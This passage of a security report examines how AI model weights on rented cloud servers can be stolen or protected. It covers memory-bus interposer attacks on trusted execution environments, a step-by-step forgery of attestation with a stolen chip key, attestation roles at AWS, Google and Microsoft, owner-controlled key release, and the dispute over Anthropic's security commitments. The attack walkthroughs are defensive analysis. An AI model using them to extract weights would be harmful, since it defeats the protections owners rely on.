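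KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced the Battering RAM attack in September 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended memory-bus attacks to DDR5, the current generation of server memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) went further by forging attestation evidence on a DDR5 server without first stealing a key.

| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
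| Disclosed | September 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Hardware cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Affected products | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
| Main result | Access to protected data | Theft of Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines, and of signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | On TDX, access to another virtual machine's memory and forged attestation |
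| Vendors' response | Intel called it out of scope; AMD planned no mitigations | Intel called it out of scope; AMD planned no mitigations | Intel and AMD coordinated the disclosure with the researchers |

Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment, so cost no longer rules out many attackers. DDRop's interposer also takes minutes to install. TDX's optional stricter mode prevents DDRop from reading another customer's memory, but an attacker can still use DDRop to forge the attestation of a virtual machine they control.

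Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms concerned, and maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) gives the same reason for not fixing Battering RAM, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) repeats it for TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

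AMD sometimes fixes physical attacks that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw in its processors' security firmware that can be exploited only with physical access, and lists updates that prevent the attack. AMD probably fixed this flaw because it could do so with new firmware.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these features are supposed to protect against physical access. According to Chuang and colleagues, the disagreement arises because chip makers rely on the data-centre operator for physical security, while many customers use the features to avoid trusting the operator. For model weights in a large cloud, the chip makers' assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger outside the building, but weak if a technician inside is the threat.

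TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's system software as well as physical access, so an interposer alone is not enough. Boot checks make that control harder for a technician to get, because an altered hypervisor should fail the check. The technician would have to break into the approved hypervisor after boot or work with someone who controls it. If the cloud company itself is the attacker, it already controls this software.

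### Why one stolen attestation key is enough

If someone copies a genuine chip's signing key, an attack can go as follows:

1. The intruder asks the key service for the key to the weights, and receives a nonce.
2. On an ordinary computer, the intruder writes a false report that contains the nonce, the approved measurement 5d20 and a public key of the intruder's own.
3. The intruder signs the report with the stolen key, whose certificate leads back to the chip maker.
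4. The key service finds nothing wrong, so it encrypts the weights' key with the intruder's public key.
5. The intruder decrypts the weights' key and can use it on any copy of the encrypted weights.

An attacker with the signing key can sign any nonce, so the nonce gives no protection against them. Chuang and colleagues used extracted Intel keys to pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while their workload ran unprotected. They used a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. This worked because they could forge the host's evidence that should have tied the GPU to the server.

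The intruder needs a key from only one machine if the key service accepts any genuine chip. In *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze, a Google confidential computing engineer, adds that a cloud company controls where jobs run, so it could send a chosen customer's work to the compromised machine.

Attackers can sometimes steal attestation secrets without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD's chips use this secret to derive a separate attestation key for each firmware version, so an attacker who has it could probably also sign attestation reports as a chip running updated firmware.

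A key service can limit the damage by accepting only particular chips. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation managing a server sign a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. The verifier then compares this identifier with the one in the chip maker's evidence. A report forged with a key stolen from an uncertified processor fails this check, even if it is otherwise valid. In Sakurai's tests on Intel processors, the check added about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD lets registered cloud companies use attestation keys that identify the company.

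These schemes still depend on physical security. If someone steals a key from a processor inside the approved data centre, reports forged with that key will pass because the processor's identifier is on the list. Sakurai's scheme lets the organisation revoke that processor's certificate without waiting for the chip maker, but the organisation must first discover the theft.

### Theft and lasting tampering

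Boot checks work best against an attacker who needs altered firmware to stay in place. For example, if a technician fits a Google server with a flash chip containing malicious firmware, that firmware should fail Titan's check at every boot.

A memory interposer is an important exception because it can stay in the server through any number of reboots without altering the firmware. Earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the memory bus, which gave operators a chance of noticing them, but the DDRop interposer runs at full speed. An operator may have to open the server to find one.

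An intruder needs to steal a model from a working server only once. In the example at the start of this section, the 18:00 reboot forces the intruder to break in again to steal the next model, but they already have a complete copy of the current one.

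## What the owner of the weights can check

The results of a cloud company's boot checks go to the cloud company, so an AI company that rents the servers may never see the measurements, even though the security of its weights depends on them. How much the AI company can check for itself depends on who signs the firmware, who sets the expected values, who runs the verifier and who sees the result.

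### Four roles, usually one company

The table gives the answers for a host server's own firmware. "Not described" means that the company's main descriptions of its system don't cover the point, though the company may have published the answer elsewhere.

| | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the firmware | Not described, but probably AWS | Google | Not described |
| Sets the expected values | Not described, but probably AWS | Google's control plane | Microsoft, in the policy of its Host Attestation Service |
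| Runs the verifier | AWS, on the Nitro Controller in each server | Google | Microsoft, in every Azure cluster |
| Sees the result | AWS; reports to customers not described | Google's schedulers and repair systems; reports to customers not described | Microsoft; reports to customers not described |

Other companies sign some of the firmware in the same server, as NVIDIA does for its GPUs. For the host's own firmware, Google has all four roles, and AWS and Microsoft seem to have most or all of them.

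Suppose the approved boot firmware has a hash of 3f, and someone writes a version with a hash of a9 that copies the server's memory. If an outsider installs this version, the server fails the check because a9 is not on the list of approved hashes. But the cloud company could sign the same version and add a9 to the list, and every server running it would then pass with genuine signatures.

A passed check therefore shows that the cloud company approved the firmware. This gives good protection against outsiders, who can't get that approval, but no protection against a company that acts against its own customer or a government that can compel it to do so. There is some protection against a single dishonest employee. Google requires several people to agree before anyone uses the signing key for Titan's firmware, so such an employee would need accomplices. This rule does little to restrain senior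 managers, who can choose those people.

If the owner of the weights kept its own list of approved hashes, a9 would fail against that list whatever the cloud company had signed. But the owner can only check a hash against the list if it receives the evidence.

### Evidence that customers can obtain

All three clouds offer customers some form of attestation, but it mostly describes the customer's own virtual machine or program rather than the boot flash, baseboard management controller (BMC) or network cards underneath.

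| Service | What it measures | Whose key signs |
|---|---|---|
| NitroTPM (AWS) | The software that boots in the customer's instance | A key that traces back to one AWS sets up when it creates the instance |
| Nitro Enclaves (AWS) | The image of the program in the enclave | The Nitro Hypervisor's key |
| Google Cloud Attestation | A confidential virtual machine | Google signs the result; the processor makers vouch for the hardware |
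| Azure Attestation | Not described in Microsoft's 2025 announcement | Not described in the same announcement |

NitroTPM gives an EC2 instance the functions of a TPM chip. It records measurements as the instance boots and can seal secrets to them (Chandrashekar, *Deep dive into NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot support in Amazon EC2*). A customer can use this to keep a disk encrypted when malware has altered the kernel, or to have a database refuse an instance that booted the wrong software. NitroTPM derives its trust from the Nitro Security Chip. A malicious host could in principle report the expected measurements for an altered instance, so the customer's evidence is only as reliable as the host checks, which the customer can't see.

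A Nitro Enclave is an isolated environment that shares no memory or processor cores with the customer's instance, according to AWS vice-president Liguori in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. It protects a program from the customer's own administrators as well as other software. The enclave requests a signed attestation document from the hypervisor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who stole the hypervisor's private key could forge these documents.

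With Google's service, the virtual machine sends Google evidence from Intel's TDX module or, on machines with AMD's SEV, from a virtual TPM. Google compares the evidence with expected values and policies that it maintains, and returns a signed token. The virtual machine then shows the token to whoever holds the secret, such as an external key manager. The token can include a nonce agreed with the keyholder.

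A keyholder that accepts the token relies on Google's verification. Google Cloud also lets customers use open-source tools to obtain reports directly from a confidential virtual machine. On a TDX machine, the customer can then itself check a chain of signatures that leads to Intel. This removes part of the process from Google's control, although Google still has physical possession of the processor.

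In its announcement, Microsoft names Azure Attestation as one of its confidential computing services but does not explain how it works. Azure's confidential virtual machines use isolation features built into processors, so their evidence probably also starts with the processor maker.

### Letting the owner hold the key

An AI company can use this evidence to decide for itself whether a server gets the key to its weights. The 2025 paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and Anthropic gives the most detailed public design. The paper treats everything outside the trusted execution environment as potentially hostile, including the cloud company. It considers three places for the key service:

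- **The cloud company's own key service, in the owner's account.** This is the most convenient choice, and some of these services can already check an enclave's evidence. But the cloud company can reach the service over the network and in the data centre, and could bypass the owner's policy.
- **A key service on a machine that the owner controls.** The machine can be in the owner's building or in another company's cloud. The host can no longer change the release policy, but the owner has to build a secure key service and write code that validates attestation evidence correctly. Both are difficult.
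- **A key service inside the trusted execution environment.** The key originates there and never leaves. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service may have to run without interruption and keep its keys in encrypted memory.

Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require a key service inside the trusted execution environment. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report that defines these levels, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

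With a key service on the owner's own machine, a release could go as follows. The hash values are invented.

1. The owner compiles the program that will run the model, and records its hash, 71b4.
2. A cloud server starts the program in a trusted execution environment and sends the owner a signed report with a fresh public key.
3. The owner's key service checks that the signature leads back to a manufacturer it trusts.
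4. It confirms that the program's hash is 71b4, that debugging is off, and that the processor's firmware is recent enough. It also checks the accelerators' reports.
5. It encrypts the key to the weights with the server's public key, sends it, and logs the release.

If the cloud company replaced the program with one that exported the weights, the hash would change and the owner would withhold the key. Signing the new program wouldn't help, because the owner checks the hash against its own list, which the cloud company can't edit.

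The check is only as independent of the cloud company as the signature in step 3. With a Nitro Enclave, AWS's hypervisor signs the evidence, so AWS could in principle sign a false report even if the owner held both the key and the list. With TDX, a dishonest cloud company would have to exploit a flaw in Intel's design or physically attack the processor to produce a false report.

#### Preventing misuse of the key service

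The owner has to keep removing old programs from the list of those allowed to receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack, in which an intruder starts a retired version with a known flaw, lets it obtain the key, and then exploits the flaw. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights, so that unexpected requests get no answer.

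Someone also has to make sure that the approved program is safe. Its code need not be secret, because the weights arrive separately as encrypted data. The owner and the cloud company can both read the source code, but if only one of them compiles it, the other can't be sure that the finished program matches. With a reproducible build, both can compile the same source and check that the results are identical down to the last bit. Every stage must be reproducible, including the packaging of the enclave image. The build computers also become attractive targets for attackers.

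NVIDIA recommends a similar division in its guide to running encrypted models. The model's provider sets the conditions for releasing the key, and a separate authority holds the expected values and runs the key service. The server operator gets neither the keys nor access to the decrypted memory. The owner relies on the operator only to keep the service running, since the operator can always switch the machine off. NVIDIA acknowledges that the design doesn't protect against physical attacks or a compromised administrator at the key-release authority, so an owner that appoints an outside authority must trust that company too.

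### Why the key also needs memory isolation

Attestation helps the owner send the key to the right program, and memory isolation stops other software on the server from reading the key and the weights afterwards. Without memory isolation, the approved hypervisor can read the weights even on a server that passes its boot check, and so can anyone who takes control of that hypervisor. If a server isolates memory but cannot attest, the owner may be sending the key to an intruder's program, and the isolation would then protect that program.

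With both in place, the owner no longer has to trust the hypervisor to keep the weights secret. The host's boot check still makes memory-bus attacks harder, because they require control of the host's system software. It can also catch altered firmware on devices that the customer's evidence doesn't cover.

The host's boot check matters more on Nitro because AWS's own hypervisor and hardware provide the isolation. The owner therefore depends directly on host firmware that only AWS verifies.

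Isolation also has to cover the accelerators. If an accelerator has no confidential mode, the designers can reserve it for the trusted execution environment on the CPU, but the weights then travel to it unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this arrangement is not airtight. The designers can instead treat the whole virtual machine as the trusted environment. The accelerator is then simpler to include, but a flaw anywhere in the machine's operating system can expose the weights.

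### Reviews, public records and contracts

Where owners can't check a host directly, they rely on what other people have checked. AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review the design of the Nitro System, and NCC Group published its report on 3 May 2023. Liguori lists seven claims that the review affirmed:

- AWS employees have no way to log in to a host.
- No administrative interface can access customers' content on the host.
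- Employees have no way to access customers' content on instance storage or encrypted storage volumes.
- Employees have no way to access encrypted data that crosses the network.
- Administrative interfaces always require authentication and authorisation.
- AWS logs all access to these interfaces.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on a host directly.

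NCC Group "found no gaps" in the design that would compromise these claims. This is good evidence that an ordinary AWS administrator can't simply look at a customer's weights, and it is more than a customer could establish alone. But a design review can't show that every server follows the design, and AWS may have changed it since 2023. None of the seven claims covers a person who opens a server and attaches equipment to it. The last claim also allows AWS to install any software it has tested and signed, so the review doesn't remove the problem of one company holding four roles.

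AWS also includes its promise of no operator access in its service terms, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The contract gives AWS a reason to keep its promise and gives the customer a legal claim if it doesn't. However, the customer has to discover the theft first, and a court can't ensure that the thief keeps no copy of the weights.

Microsoft's Code Transparency Services make it harder for a company to approve firmware in secret. The service is a ledger that runs inside a trusted execution environment, and nobody can change its entries later. Microsoft uses it to record firmware from its own teams and suppliers. If verifiers accepted only firmware in the ledger, Microsoft would have to record the memory-copying version, a9, before a server running it could pass attestation. The entry would remain, so Microsoft could not later deny having approved that version.

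The ledger can't show that a9 is harmless. Someone has to examine the code, which is the purpose of the outside reviews under the Open Compute Project's SAFE programme. Someone independent also has to read the ledger and ask about unexplained entries. Microsoft said in 2025 that it would let customers run their own ledgers, but did not specify in the announcement whether they can inspect the entries for Azure's host firmware. If they can, the ledger is a stronger substitute for direct checking than a one-off review, because it covers each new release.

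### The dispute over Anthropic's compute providers

In 2025, a dispute on the forum LessWrong raised the question of how far an AI company can vouch for weights on other companies' servers. The dispute concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. In the version then in force, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, but excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

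Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Anthropic's Claude models in ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the servers. The team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it chose, and Anthropic probably had no cameras or tamper-proof logs of its own that would reveal this. Habryka argued that a competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

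Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider attempting such a theft worth the risk within a year. The complaint was that the policy promised protection that Anthropic could not deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same standard in every environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the policy did not cover the scenario because it excluded sophisticated insiders. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, and thought that people without authorised access to the weights would find them quite difficult to extract, though he was not confident of this.

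Another participant objected that Habryka had not analysed the cloud companies' compensating controls, the other measures that limit what insiders can do. The weights might run in a locked-down environment that receives keys only when needed, inside a building designed to guard against insiders. Some of these companies also host top-secret government work. On this view, a host's controls may be adequate even without a technical guarantee against the host.

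Habryka's technical premise is strong for ordinary servers, because they hold the weights unencrypted in memory. Memory-bus attacks such as TEE.fail extend it to some servers with trusted execution environments. But a thief would also have to get past guards, logs and colleagues, and nobody in the dispute produced evidence of how well these safeguards protect the machines that run Claude. Habryka treated the confidential inference paper as a sign that current data centres fall short of its recommendations. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper describes a reference design, which is weak evidence of what Anthropic's hosts had installed.

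The two sides also disagreed about the word "insider". Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with the relevant access, and estimated that including people at the cloud companies would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky counted only people with authorised access to the weights, and thought most of them worked at Anthropic. The policy's definition depends on access to systems, which could include a cloud company's staff. However, in the policy's change log, Anthropic justified the exclusion by referring to the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft, which favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic (2026) describes the May 2025 change that introduced the exclusion as a minor revision.

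#### What Anthropic's policy says now

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording, but Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, no longer lists which attackers are in scope and has no clause about staff at compute providers. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, but the policy still doesn't say whether it aims to protect its weights from the companies that host them.

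The new policy sets a higher standard for AI that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. Developers should be able to argue convincingly that theft of the weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state backs the thief. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it alone. Under the recommendation, companies bound by a credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If such a regime is ever created, this could matter for Google and Microsoft, which develop AI and also host Anthropic's models.

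Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have responded publicly to the dispute. Anthropic has since announced related work. On 19 October, it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), because it is building its own data centres and using more bare-metal servers. It aims to make most of the security improvements on its list by July 2027, but the public version leaves out the details. It also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

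According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company considered a project in February 2026 to study whether it could use confidential computing throughout the development of its models, but chose two others. One of those produced a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that someone had replaced or altered the model on a server, but not that someone had copied the weights, because the original would keep producing the same outputs.
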